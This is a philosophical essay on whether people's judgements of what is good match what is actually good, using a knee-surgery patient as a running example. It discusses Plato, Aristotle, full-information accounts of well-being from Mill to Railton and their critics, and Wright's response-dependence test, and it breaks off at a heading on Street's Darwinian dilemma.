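# Why human judgements of "good" usually track actual goodness, and when they fail

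## What it means for a judgement of goodness to be right

When people call a job, a friend's advice or a new law good and act on that judgement, they nearly always do so before knowing everything relevant. How far to trust such judgements is a question for ethics, the part of philosophy concerned with what is good and how to live, and for metaethics, which studies what goodness is and how anyone could know about it. One fairly optimistic answer is that when something looks good to a person, that person would usually still call it good after learning more. To assess whether that is true, we first need to know what it means for a judgement of goodness to be right.

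Take a patient with a worn knee whose surgeon proposes to replace the joint. She listens for twenty minutes, reads a leaflet and decides that the operation is good. She is the *judge*, the person who decides whether something is good. How good the operation seems to her that afternoon, with the information and time she has, is its *apparent goodness*. Now suppose she knew a great deal more: how often new joints become infected at this hospital, how her own blood clots, what the exercises feel like in the sixth week, how far she will walk in five years. How good she would then hold the operation to be is, by default, its *actual goodness*. The test that compares the two is the *fuller-information standard*: her judgement passes if she would endorse it knowing more of the relevant facts and reasoning without error. (Some philosophers go further and define a person's good by a test of this sort,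 in what they call full-information accounts.)

The standard compares the patient's judgement with the one she would make if she were better informed, not with the judgement of her surgeon, her family or most patients. She can therefore be wrong even when everyone around her agrees with her. Her judgement can also be reasonable but wrong, as when she checks everything a patient could check and an infection that nobody could have foreseen ruins the joint. She can never apply the standard fully, because nobody has all the information. A year's hindsight is about the closest she will get.

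### Good what, and good for whom?

"The operation is good" can mean at least three things. It may be good of its kind, meaning the surgeon did it well. It may be good for the patient. Or it may be morally good. An operation can easily be good in one of these senses but not another. A surgeon can replace a knee flawlessly in someone who needed only physiotherapy. And even if an operation helps the patient enormously, the hospital may have been wrong to perform it that week if it moved her ahead of people in worse pain because she donates to the hospital.

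Geach argued in *Good and Evil* that nothing is simply good or bad, only a good or bad thing of some kind. If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They couldn't establish that it is a good car by pooling information in this way, because what makes a car good depends on its being a car. Once we understand what kind of thing is being judged, Geach thought, the judgement doesn't depend on people's tastes. Someone who cares nothing for cricket but understands the game can still say what a good batting wicket is. Caesar's murder was bad for him as a living creature, but a fine end for him as a man who hoped people would worship him as a god, and as something his killers did, it was a good or bad act. Geach thought it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good *event*. Critics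 dispute this last claim, since a missile in perfect working order can be an excellent missile and still, it seems, simply be bad. Even with that dispute unresolved, it helps to ask what kind of thing is being called good, and for whom, before trying to check the judgement.

Goodness of a kind is the easiest to check without anyone's approval, at least where the kind has a definite job, which is less clear for poems and jokes. The correct answer to 17 × 24 is 408 whether or not the person who set the question likes it, and an X-ray shows whether a new joint sits straight. What is good for a person falls in between. Instruments and diaries can record how far the patient walks and how much she hurts, but she has to judge whether the gain was worth the lost months. Under the fuller-information standard, the final check is still a kind of approval, the approval she would give if she were better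 informed.

Moral judgements are the hardest judgements of goodness to check from the outside. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. It seems odd for a man to believe that eating meat is permissible only because a moral expert told him so, but not for him to believe that Tartu is in Estonia only because a geography expert told him so. He could also reasonably ask the same moral expert which charity saves the most lives per dollar. The paper argues that the oddity comes from deferring to a peer, someone no better informed or clearer-headed than oneself, and doesn't show that there are no moral facts for an expert to report. Even if this explanation is right, people can't score a moral adviser the way they can score a weather forecaster by counting wet days.

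### Three sources of error

The patient can misjudge the surgery because she lacks a fact, such as that she has an undiagnosed clotting disorder that makes it dangerous. She can also have the facts but weigh them badly, for example by refusing surgery because of weeks of pain when she knows the benefit will last fifteen years. Or she can be wrong about her own later attitudes. She is sure that she will go back to hill-walking and love it, but although the knee works perfectly after surgery, she finds that she now prefers her garden and thinks the operation was not worth the trouble. A blood test would have revealed the clotting disorder, and comparing the pain and benefit on paper might have helped her weigh them properly, but neither would have told her that she would come to prefer her garden.

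That last kind of mistake is possible because a judgement of goodness is usually about the future. Barney, in *Plato on the Desire for the Good*, points out that Plato's Socrates identifies the good with the beneficial, so calling a thing good amounts to predicting what it will do for the person who gets it, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong.

Bad weighing can be shallow or deep. Barney compares a diner who wants pepper but reaches for the salt, an example she takes from another scholar, with Archelaus, the tyrant in Plato's *Gorgias* who thinks that power without wisdom is worth having. She regards both as making the same kind of cognitive mistake. But a word is enough to correct the diner, while the tyrant's error is part of a network of false beliefs about value, and he will fight anyone who tries to correct it. This is awkward for the fuller-information standard, because a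 tyrant might know every ordinary fact and still approve of his life. Plato would still say that he is wrong, but he would be right by that standard unless "reasoning without error" already rules out mistakes about what matters.

### Tracking, and what "usually" means

Suppose a patient says yes to whatever her surgeon proposes, and her surgeon is careful and proposes only what helps. Her judgements are all correct, but her own scrutiny has contributed nothing to that, because she would also have called a useless operation good if he had recommended it in the same tone of voice.

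*Tracking* requires apparent goodness to vary with actual goodness, and for a reason, so a good record is not enough. The natural test is whether she would have judged the operation differently if it had been bad, a condition theorists of knowledge call sensitivity. In her case, the test must also assume that the surgeon still proposed the operation, since he would normally have ruled out a bad one before she heard of it. Her trust tracks goodness indirectly, through him, as long as his proposals depend on what helps. If the hospital starts paying him by the operation, her verdicts may stop tracking anything useful, even though she will feel just as confident in them.

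Schechter's *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics* discusses the argument that moral realism, the view that moral facts hold independently of what anyone thinks, is incompatible with a satisfying explanation of how people could judge those facts reliably. Whether or not realism is true, an unexplained match between judgement and goodness gives us little reason to expect the match to continue in unfamiliar cases.

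A judgement can also fail by changing in response to something irrelevant. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of the experimental literature, treats a moral judgement as reliable when it is sensitive only to factors that we endorse as morally relevant. It reports some evidence that people's verdicts shift with the order in which they see moral dilemmas or with a passing feeling of disgust, but cautions that the evidence is not strong because of limited data and methodological problems. A patient's judgement would fail in this way if she turned against her operation because the waiting room smelled bad.

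The share of things judged good that are good, called *predictive value*, depends partly on how many of the options were good to begin with. It also depends on whether the options reached the judge by chance, through a filter, or from someone who wanted a yes. If a patient is in a hospital where committees have already rejected the doubtful procedures, most of what looks good to her will be good. If she chooses from the brochures of private clinics, some of which sell treatments that do nothing, she will be wrong far more often, even though her ability to judge is the same. So "human judgements of good are usually right" has no definite truth value until someone specifies which judgements, about which options. A lifetime of sound choices among ordinary dinners and friends is evidence about choices of that kind, and it carries over to options designed to please only if the same things still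 make them look good.

### Aristotle and Plato on the apparent good

In Book III, chapter 4 of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that the object of wish is, without qualification, the good, but that each person wishes for what seems good to him. In a good person, the two coincide. He rejects the view that we wish only for what is good, because it implies that a man who chooses wrongly does not wish for what he is wishing for, since that thing is bad. He also rejects the view that we wish simply for whatever seems good. Different and even contrary things seem good to different people, so on that view nothing is by nature an object of wish.

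Aristotle explains this by comparison with the body. Things that are really healthy are healthy for people in good condition, while other things are healthy for the sick. The same goes for what is bitter, sweet, hot or heavy. Likewise, the good person judges each case correctly, and Aristotle calls such a person a "standard and measure" of what is noble and pleasant. The comparison leaves open whether the good person detects goodness or in some way determines it.

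The fuller-information standard gives the judge more facts, while Aristotle's requires the judge to have a sound character. He might have thought facts insufficient because a man with a fever who learns exactly what is in his drink may still find it bitter. But somebody has to identify the good person, and if the only way to do so is to check whether their judgements are correct, the standard is not much use to anyone who does not already know the answer. Aristotle holds that pleasure misleads people in most cases, because it seems good even when it is not.

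Plato had already explained more exactly, in *Protagoras*, how this misleading works. Socrates lists goods that hurt, including a physician's burning, cutting, drugging and starving, and gets people to agree that they call these treatments good because of the health that follows. He argues that people choose badly because pleasures and pains, like physical objects, look larger when they are near and smaller when they are far away. To a patient, surgery on Thursday looks larger than the fifteen years of climbing stairs easily that would follow. This "power of appearance" confuses us, so we choose things and later regret them. An "art of measuring" would show us the true size of each pleasure and pain.

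Repentance is an early relative of the fuller-information standard, since the earlier judgement counts as wrong by the person's own later judgement. The comparison with eyesight also makes correction look feasible, because an error that grows with nearness is regular enough to allow for. But Plato's measuring art depends on the large assumption that people call things good or bad only by the standard of pleasure and pain. Socrates asks them to name another standard and supposes that they cannot, which gives him a single unit for measuring everything. Without that assumption, the patient can still weigh weeks of pain against years of comfort, but it is much less clear how she should weigh pain against, say, her dread of depending on her children.

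Storey's *Mere Appearances* gives a more pessimistic reading of Plato, arguing that the *Protagoras*, the *Gorgias* and the *Republic* share the view that evaluative appearances are almost always false. On this reading, a false appearance persists even for someone who knows better, as a straight stick in water goes on looking bent. In the *Protagoras*, this power of appearance belongs particularly to short-term bodily pleasures such as food, drink and sex. If Plato meant this generally, he denied that what looks good usually is good. His case is strongest for the pleasures he had in mind, and for people who judge by appearances without any knowledge to set against them. The scalpel may still look just as large to a patient who has asked questions and slept on the answers, but that patient has some knowledge to judge by.

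### The guise of the good

Near the end of the same argument, Plato has Socrates claim that nobody willingly pursues what he thinks bad. Later philosophers turned this into the thesis of the *guise of the good*. *Guise of the Good* (Tenenbaum 2013) states it as the view that whatever an agent desires or pursues, the agent in some way thinks good. The thesis is attractive because it makes action intelligible. If someone wants a saucer of mud for no purpose at all, we can hardly understand him. Opponents cite the losing squash player who feels an urge to smash his racket against his opponent, and Augustine, who stole a pear because it was forbidden. Many defenders reply that a desire is more like an appearance than a belief, so hitting the opponent can seem good to the player for a moment even if he does not believe it is. Tenenbaum thinks examples alone will not settle the dispute.

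Even if the thesis is true in its strongest form, it ties wanting only to *seeming* good. Tenenbaum notes that most if not all of its defenders accept that people often pursue things that are not in fact good, and the thesis does not imply how often. But it can give desire an aim. Hobbes held that "good" is merely each man's name for whatever he desires, and on that view a desire cannot be wrong. Barney reads Plato as holding the reverse, that we desire things because we already take them to be good. On this reading, in desiring things we are trying to get something right, although our desires can be expected to go "no better than our thinking". When the patient learns of her clotting disorder and cancels the operation, Hobbes can say that she has stopped wanting it, and Plato can add that she has discovered she was wrong to think it good.

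## Goodness as what a fully informed judge would want

A philosopher who starts from desire, as Hobbes did, can also say that the patient was wrong about her operation, by making her good depend on what she would want if she knew more rather than on what she wants today. Her desire for the operation was then a mistake because she would have lost it on learning of her clotting disorder. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) describes similar cases. A thirsty person stops wanting a drink on learning that the glass contains poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses the wish on hearing that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. The later desire looks better than the earlier one, and the new information seems to have improved it.

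This idea gives the simplest explanation of why apparent goodness would track actual goodness. If the patient's good is what a better informed version of her would want, then her judgement today and the judgement that determines her good come from the same person, with the same tastes and fears. They differ only where a missing fact or a mistake in reasoning changes her conclusion. Most of what she doesn't know about the operation, such as the year the hospital opened, wouldn't change it. So she can reach the fully informed verdict while knowing far less, as long as she has the few facts that would change her mind.

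### From Mill's judges to Brandt's therapy

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces full-information accounts back to John Stuart Mill. Jeremy Bentham had identified a person's good with the sensation of pleasure, but Mill proposed a test by competent judges. As Sobel states it, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, then that option does more for their well-being, whatever else is true of the two. Mill himself used the test to rank pleasures, and relied on the preference of all or almost all who had experienced both. For the patient, the competent judges would be people who have lived with a worn knee and then an artificial one. This is practical, since she can telephone such people. But a former patient who hates hills is a poor guide for someone who loves them, and nobody has lived through the same fifteen years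 both with and without the operation.

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, replaced experience with foresight. He wrote that if we explain goodness through desire at all, something is good if a person would desire it given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it would be like. Similarly, he thought a person's good on the whole would be what she would now want if she accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to her. The forecast has to be emotional as well as intellectual because the patient may know that recovery takes twelve weeks and still have no idea what the ninth week is like, when she is bored and sore and can't drive.

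In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed a standard for moral judgements that doesn't refer to any particular person's desires. In his view, something has a moral quality if any *ideal observer* would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, has no personal stake or special passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would have made the definition circular. An ideal observer is well suited to judging whether the hospital wronged the people it kept waiting, which the patient is badly placed to judge because she benefited. The observer is less suited to judging what is good for her, where her own fondness for hills ought to count for more than a stranger's indifference to them.

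Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that Richard Brandt wanted "good" to mean "rational to desire", and counted a thing as rational to desire if a person would desire it after what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. In this procedure, the person draws on the science of her day, facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and logic. She repeatedly and vividly pictures every item of this information that could affect the desire, and nobody tells her what she ought to want. Murphy (1999) quotes Brandt's summary of the procedure as the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information".

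Suppose the patient dreads the anaesthetic because an uncle died under one decades ago. She repeatedly goes over the present death rate and pictures a ward full of people waking up. In Brandt's sense, her dread is irrational if it fades and rational if it persists however often she does this, even if her anaesthetist finds it absurd. Brandt also required only available information. If nobody could have discovered the infection that later ruined her joint, her desire for the operation passes his test, although by the fuller-information standard she was wrong to want it.

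### Railton's advisor

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, kept the fully informed person but asked what she would want for her actual, less informed self, rather than what she would want for herself. The answers can differ because someone who knows everything has different needs from someone who doesn't. A fully informed patient has no use for a second opinion, for example, but she might well want her actual self to seek one. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and longs to work on hard problems. That longing is a poor guide to what would be a good life for the labourer.

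Railton therefore distinguishes A, the actual person, from A+, the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. A+ knows the laws of nature and all the facts about A's body, mind, circumstances and history, and never errs in choosing means to ends. We ask A+ what he would want A to want if he found himself in A's position. In another 1986 essay, *Facts and Values*, which Shemmer quotes, Railton says a person's good consists in "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his actual position while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and "entirely free of cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality".

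Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, whereas clear fluids would soon help. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear fluids. He would still want Lonnie to want them, so on Railton's account they are good for Lonnie.

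The patient's advisor knows about the clotting disorder and about the patient's later preference for her garden. Imagining herself in the patient's place, the advisor might want the patient to want physiotherapy and a blood test. In that case the operation is not good for the patient, even if she longs for it and her family approves. If the patient's blood clotted normally and she were going to walk the hills for another fifteen years, the advisor might want her to want surgery on Thursday. The advisor would know only the odds of an infection that depends on pure chance, because the present facts and the laws of nature don't settle whether it will happen. Surgery could then be good for the patient in Railton's sense and still turn out badly, whereas Sidgwick's perfect forecast would have included the infection.

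According to Railton, the advisor's wants do not *make* the operation good or bad. The facts behind those wants do, such as the state of the patient's blood and joints, what she enjoys and what she could learn to enjoy. He compares a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and conditions, and who gives a one-in-five probability to a certain rate of decay in a piece of uranium. She gives that figure because the physical facts make the probability one in five, and it wouldn't change if she gave another. (Whether goodness is nonetheless response-dependent, consisting partly in the responses of suitable judges, is a separate question.)

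Railton offers this as an account of what is good *for* someone, and he treats moral rightness separately. He accepts that things others find repulsive may really be good for some people, as power might be for Archelaus. He would rather call cruelty morally bad than insist that it could never be part of anyone's good.

### Whether one mind could hold all the facts

Several critics doubt that anyone could be fully informed in the way these definitions need. Velleman objected that the same facts can be represented in different ways, which can affect desire differently. The surgeon might tell the patient that nineteen joints in twenty last fifteen years, or show her a photograph of one that didn't. Both are accurate, but she might want the operation after hearing the figure and refuse it after seeing the photograph. Brandt's instruction to picture the facts vividly doesn't settle which representation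 to use, so there may be two answers to what she would want.

Sobel's later view suggests a partial reply. He thinks the information should give the person an accurate understanding of what an option would be like for her. That rules out some vivid representations, such as an accurate film of a surgeon sawing through bone, which would mislead a patient about her own experience because she will be asleep. Brandt's repetition helps too, since she can look at the photograph until it no longer shocks her. But two honest descriptions of the ninth week might still leave her wanting different things. If they do, it seems reasonable to conclude that there is no definite fact about which option is better for her, at least on that point. Railton already allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case several options are equally good.

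Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had called the whole approach unworkable. For example, to compare all the first kisses she might have had, a person would have to know what each is like, but after one kiss she can no longer experience another as her first. Larger choices raise the same difficulty. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks how anyone can choose between a religious life and a secular one, or between business and the arts, when each choice would turn them into a different person with different loves and hates. Knowing a devout life from the inside may involve finding a secular one empty, and someone living a secular life may find prayer pointless. The advisor can't hold both points of view at once. She might live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but she has to remember both to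 compare them, and by then she remembers each as someone changed by the other.

Railton had anticipated part of this worry. We seem able to say fairly definitely how a person's desires would change if a few of their beliefs did. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change of belief can be a long series of small ones, so we might extrapolate step by step from A to A+. This works only if the order of the steps makes no difference in the end, which Railton admits is a big "if". Loeb's cases of the poison and the attorney are single steps, so they don't show whether the order matters. A patient who hears about the complications before the success stories may stay more cautious than one who hears the success stories first. If no later fact removes the difference, there is no single verdict that A+ would reach.

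The strength of this objection depends on the choice. Life with a new knee and life without one differ in pain and in walking, but the patient is recognisably the same person in both, and she remembers being able to walk well. We can make reasonable sense of her comparing the two with full knowledge of both. It is much harder to make sense of her comparing either with forty years in a convent. The objection therefore counts mainly against the claim that each person has a definite good across every life open to them. In 2009 Sobel still thought informed-desire accounts of well-being were the most plausible available, though he conceded that he had not answered all the serious criticisms of them, including his own.

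### Whether the informed self still speaks for the patient

Even if A+ had a single verdict, the patient might not have to accept it. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Rosati starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Learning everything would change someone a great deal. A patient who had vividly taken in the suffering of everyone in the hospital might come to find her own knee trivial, or might become callous about pain in general. The actual patient could then object that the informed person is "not really her", a phrase of Rosati's that Shemmer quotes.

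Rosati doesn't think this settles the matter. As Shemmer reports, she allows that the informed self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense. We can give its reactions authority as long as they address the concerns that made us seek more information. The patient wanted to know whether she would walk without pain, and an advisor who knows the answer addresses that concern, unless she has learned so much that she no longer cares about bodies. Railton's version avoids some of the trouble by asking the advisor only about the patient's situation. He adds that most of us would feel we had reason to doubt a desire if we discovered that our informed selves would want us not to have it. That is plausible when the advisor can point to a blood test, but less so when she can point only to her altered character.

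Rosati also argued that these accounts identify a person with her current motivations, and so cannot properly handle the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals belong among her motivations. If the patient is timid but wishes she were braver, the advisor can take account of the wish as well as the timidity. (Preferences that people form by learning to want only what they can get raise a related problem.)

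More recently, in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) asks how the account deals with things that are good in themselves. In his example, David is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks why a fully informed David would want him to want to go. If only the informed David can tell, Zhuang argues, then what is good for David seems to rest on what David thinks is good for him, which is circular. If the answer is that David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, and the account can't explain why music might be good for someone who has never heard any. If the answer is that David would become a music lover, it isn't clear why that gives him a reason to go now, when he may feel nothing on hearing a band.

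Railton's description of Lonnie suggests a possible solution. It includes Lonnie's ability to acquire new tastes among the facts that settle what is good for him. David's capacity to enjoy music is likewise a fact about him today, even if it doesn't yet explain any desire of his. Sobel similarly points out that eating pineapple could benefit someone who doesn't want to eat it but would love the taste. David's capacity therefore makes the festival good for him as he is now, and not just for the person he might become, though it doesn't show that he has a reason to go before he knows any of this.

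### Shemmer's repair

Shemmer asks the more basic question of what standard A+ should use in advising A. If A+ wanted leisure for himself and hard work for A, we would conclude that A+ was being unkind, not that hard work was good for A. Requiring A+ to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because benevolence means aiming at another person's well-being, which is what the definition was meant to explain. Shemmer instead requires that the advice be reasonable, that A+ could in principle justify it to someone A has good reason to trust, and that the procedure yield a definite answer.

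Shemmer then tries four readings of the definition. On the literal reading, A+ wants the patient simply to stop wanting the operation, with nothing in her history to explain the change, and it would usually be unreasonable to wish such a break on anyone. On the second, A+ imagines the patient with all of A+'s information, but that patient would just be A+ again. On the third, A+ imagines telling the patient what she ought to want, which would make the change intelligible but still leave A+ with no standard for choosing the advice. Shemmer keeps the fourth reading, which provides that standard. A+ may want the patient to have a desire only if it would be rational for the patient to adopt it on learning of A+'s wish, because A+ could offer a justification that the patient, or someone she trusts, could check.

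This works well when the patient lacks an ordinary fact. She wants to live, and anyone can read the blood test that reveals her clotting disorder. Shemmer's example is a man about to drink petrol that he thinks is gin. It works badly when she is wrong about her own later attitudes. Shemmer imagines a man who wants to see an action film. His informed self has seen it, hated it, and wishes he had gone to a drama. But it is a good action film, so no fact that others can check shows that the man would fail to get what he now wants. His informed self has only his own experience to go on, and the repaired definition rules that out as a basis for his advice. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the definition or our intuition that the drama would have been better for the man. The patient who will come to prefer her garden is in the same position.

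The repair may cover slightly more cases than Shemmer allows. If the patient already wants to avoid an operation she will regret, a survey of regret among earlier patients is public evidence about how to get what she wants. The survey gives the advisor a justification that other people can check, though it won't reveal her future love of gardening.

### Why a subjectivist should idealise at all

David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), asked what entitles people who explain goodness through desire to appeal to informed desires rather than actual ones. As Sobel presents the argument, Enoch compares desires to a watch. We clean a watch because we want it to show the right time, which doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to clean the watch. Similarly, giving someone more information makes sense if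 her desires are a way of detecting what is good for her. But subjectivists about well-being hold that things are good for people because people desire them, so they can't appeal to a good that is independent of desire. They seem to have to say either that poison is good for a thirsty man who unknowingly wants to drink it, or that informed desires count merely because they give more plausible answers.

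Sobel replies that there is an independent fact for the information to get right, but it concerns what the option would be like rather than its value. He describes a careful ice-cream tasting in which people cleanse their palates between flavours and the organisers vary the order, so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't always affect the same flavour. The organisers can do this without any view about which flavour ought to win. Information matters to the subjectivist for the same reason, because a desire based on a false picture of a thing is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing as it really is. If the patient pictures a week of discomfort followed by the hills, she wants something that no hospital can provide.

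Enoch also argued that subjectivists have a natural reason to favour actual desires, since a good that we don't actually want would be alien to us. Sobel replied that visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and that it would be odd for them to feel alienated from the preferences they form as a result. Enoch returned to the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

I think Sobel's answer on information is better, though it justifies less than the definitions demand. An accurate picture of life with and without the operation doesn't require knowledge of every fact, and Sobel notes that David Lewis, who held a similar view, required only completely accurate powers of imagination. Even if Enoch is right, fuller information still improves the patient's judgement, just as cleaning improves the watch, but her fully informed verdict is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

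### How close today's verdict comes

Railton defines what is good for a patient as what A+, a version of her with all the facts and no mistakes in reasoning, would want her to want. If A+ wants her to want an operation, then it is good for her by definition. But we can't learn from this definition how often the actual patient agrees with A+, just as we can't learn from the definition of a metre whether a particular ruler is accurate. A new fact can also move her further from A+'s view. Learning that artificial joints can become infected might put her off an operation that A+ favours, until she learns how rarely it happens. Researchers can't compare her judgement with A+'s because nobody can produce A+, and Railton warns that giving people information may change the very desires we are trying to measure. Researchers can only see how judgements shift as people learn somewhat more.

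Railton does offer a reason to expect some agreement, which he calls the *wants/interests mechanism*. In his story, Lonnie gives in and drinks the milk, feels worse, and then notices a sign for 7-Up, a clear drink he knows from home. He drinks several bottles and wakes up the next day feeling much better. After more trips and more illness, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he feels that way, though he may not understand why they help. Trial and error has brought his wants closer to his interests. Railton thinks something like this mechanism must exist, because creatures that felt no better when they met their basic needs would not have lasted long. He does not claim that this argument is any stronger than the argument that human eyes should be able to see things the size of our predators.

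The mechanism can easily fail. Human wants are flexible, so people can adapt to new surroundings, but their wants can also drift far from their interests. Culture passes on what earlier generations learned, but it can also teach people to want what is bad for them. Railton thinks it is not unusual for someone to live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests. He predicts that people will usually judge their own interests better than others can, and that they will improve with experience. He also expects them to agree most where they are most alike and where trial and error works without specialist knowledge. He doesn't claim to know that these predictions are true. If they are, the patient has better grounds for trusting her judgement about what to drink on a hot day than about an operation she has never had.

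## Whether judgement detects goodness or settles it

Suppose a fully informed version of the knee patient would approve of exactly those operations that are good for her. Philosophers who agree about that can still disagree about why. Her informed self may approve of an operation because it is good, in which case her approval detects its goodness, or the operation may be good because her informed self approves of it, in which case her approval settles the matter. This question goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes those acts pious, while Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious.

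Whether judgement detects goodness or settles it affects how much there is to explain. If the approval of good judges settles what is good, then good judges can't all be wrong, and we only need to ask how far ordinary judges fall short of them. If goodness doesn't depend on anyone's approval, even the best judges might be wrong about it, and their success needs an explanation, just as the accuracy of eyesight does.

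### Wright's test

The philosopher Crispin Wright proposed a way to tell the two cases apart. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, he started from what he called the *basic equation*:

x is F if and only if S judges that x is F, under certain conditions.

Here x is a thing, F is a quality and S is a judge. Socrates and Euthyphro could both accept an equation like this for piety, so we can't tell from its truth which of them is right. Wright proposed looking at how we know the equation is true and what we have to include in the conditions.

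We need conditions because people misjudge colours in dim light or when they aren't paying attention. For redness, Wright asks for an object in plain view, in outdoor light at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must be attentive, have normal eyesight, understand what "red" means and have no doubt that all of this holds. These are conditions people meet every day, not ideal ones.

The basic equation can give the wrong result when creating good conditions for judging a thing would change it. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. If someone turned on the light to judge its colour, it would turn green. The basic equation then implies that the chameleon wasn't red in the dark, because a judge in good conditions wouldn't have called it red. Wright therefore put the conditions first in his *provisional equation*, which says that if the conditions hold, then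 x is F if and only if S judges that x is F. This leaves open what colour the chameleon is in the dark.

Before concluding that judgement settles whether something is F, Wright checks that the equation meets four conditions. One is that it must be *a priori*, meaning that anyone who understands the concept can know it is true by reflection, without checking cases. Piazza (2011), in *An Epistemology for the Platonist?*, explains why this condition matters. If observers merely detect a quality, their success depends on how their senses and surroundings happen to work, so we would have to investigate to learn that they succeed. Reflection on the concept is enough if their judgement is what makes something F.

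The conditions must also be *substantial*, so they can't just be "whatever it takes" to judge correctly. An observer in whatever state it takes to get colours right will get colours right, but the same is true of forecasters and the weather, and their judgements don't determine the weather. *Independence* requires that the conditions don't presuppose any facts about which things are F, since something other than the judgement would then have settled those facts. Finally, the *extremal condition* requires that there be no better explanation of why the equation meets the other requirements than that judgement settles the facts. Wright's example is pain. Anyone who understands what pain is will judge that she is in pain if and only if she is, and we can know this by reflection. But this is because she can't fail to notice her pain, not because her judgement creates it.

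Wright thinks that colour passes all four tests but shape does not. To judge whether an object is pear-shaped, an observer has to look at it from several sides, and it has to keep its shape while she walks around it. Her judgement therefore depends on facts about its shape before she has finished making it. Several people looking from different sides at once would avoid this problem. But we also measure shapes, and when a ruler and a careful look disagree, we believe the ruler. The two usually agree, but we could learn that only from experience, not from the meaning of the word "square". So our eyes detect shapes, whereas our judgements in good conditions partly settle what is red.

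Not everyone accepts this conclusion even for colour. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of lecture notes, discusses an objection from Mark Johnston. We can explain why John believes that a tomato is red by saying that it is red. If being red is equivalent to being believed red by observers in good conditions, we should be able to substitute one for the other in this explanation. But it explains nothing to say that John believes the tomato is red because he is looking carefully in good light and believes it is red. The objection assumes that we can swap claims in an explanation whenever we know a priori that they are equivalent. If that assumption is true, the objection threatens judgement-dependence for any quality that we use to explain people's beliefs. Goodness may be one, since a patient might say she came to approve of her operation because it was good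 for her.

### Why values fit neither pattern

Wright's test case for moral qualities is the judgement that a remark by Jones was "culpably insensitive". To judge it well, a person has to look closely at Jones's motives and at the consequences he could have foreseen. She must make no errors of logic or non-moral fact, overlook nothing relevant and give the case her full attention. But someone could do all this and still misjudge the remark because she thinks other people's feelings don't matter. Wright therefore adds that she must be a morally suitable judge, with the right principles or sentiments.

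This addition makes the equation fail two of his tests. We can't say which principles are right without already relying on moral facts, so the conditions aren't independent. And if "suitable" just means having whatever it takes to judge correctly, the conditions aren't substantial. We can check someone's eyesight and the lighting without first settling which things are red, but whether someone is fit to judge moral questions is itself partly a moral question. Aristotle's appeal to the good person as the measure of what is good had the same difficulty.

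Wright doesn't conclude that moral qualities are like shapes. An object's shape is connected with its size, solidity and motion, and we can use light, eyes and evolution to explain how people come to judge shapes accurately. He thinks there is "no inkling" of a similar explanation for moral judgement. A critic could reply that cruelty has effects too, such as injuries and frightened children. But those effects seem to come from what the cruel person did, and we still need to explain how we detect that it was also wrong.

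The patient's own good may do better on Wright's test, because full-information accounts describe a suitable judge of it without using moral terms. That description doesn't presuppose which operations are good for her, unless "reasoning without error" also rules out mistakes about what is worth having. This wider reading is the one that would count against Plato's tyrant Archelaus. So the full-information standard can be read so that judgement settles what is good, or so that a well-informed tyrant is mistaken, but it is hard to see how one reading could do both.

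This case also differs from colour. People meet the conditions for judging a tomato's colour whenever they look at one in daylight, but nobody ever has the full information required for judging an operation. A provisional equation applies only when its conditions hold, so it would not apply to any real operation. We would have to go back to the basic equation and ask what the patient would judge if she were fully informed. That brings back the chameleon problem that Railton's advisor was meant to avoid, because so much information would change the patient.

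Another worry is that goodness would change whenever people's responses did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Simon Blackburn's point that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, this would not make it permissible. It would mean only that "everybody has deteriorated". Defenders can answer by tying the quality to people's actual present responses, which philosophers call *rigidification*. If we define red as whatever looks red to normal people as they are today, grass will still be green after a drug makes it look red to everyone. Similarly, maltreating animals would still be wrong in a crueller future, because people today disapprove of it. But rigidification doesn't correct mistakes that everyone already shares. A citizen of a slave-owning city could have fixed the standard in the same way by his neighbours' responses, and slavery would then have counted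 as permissible in his sense of the word.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

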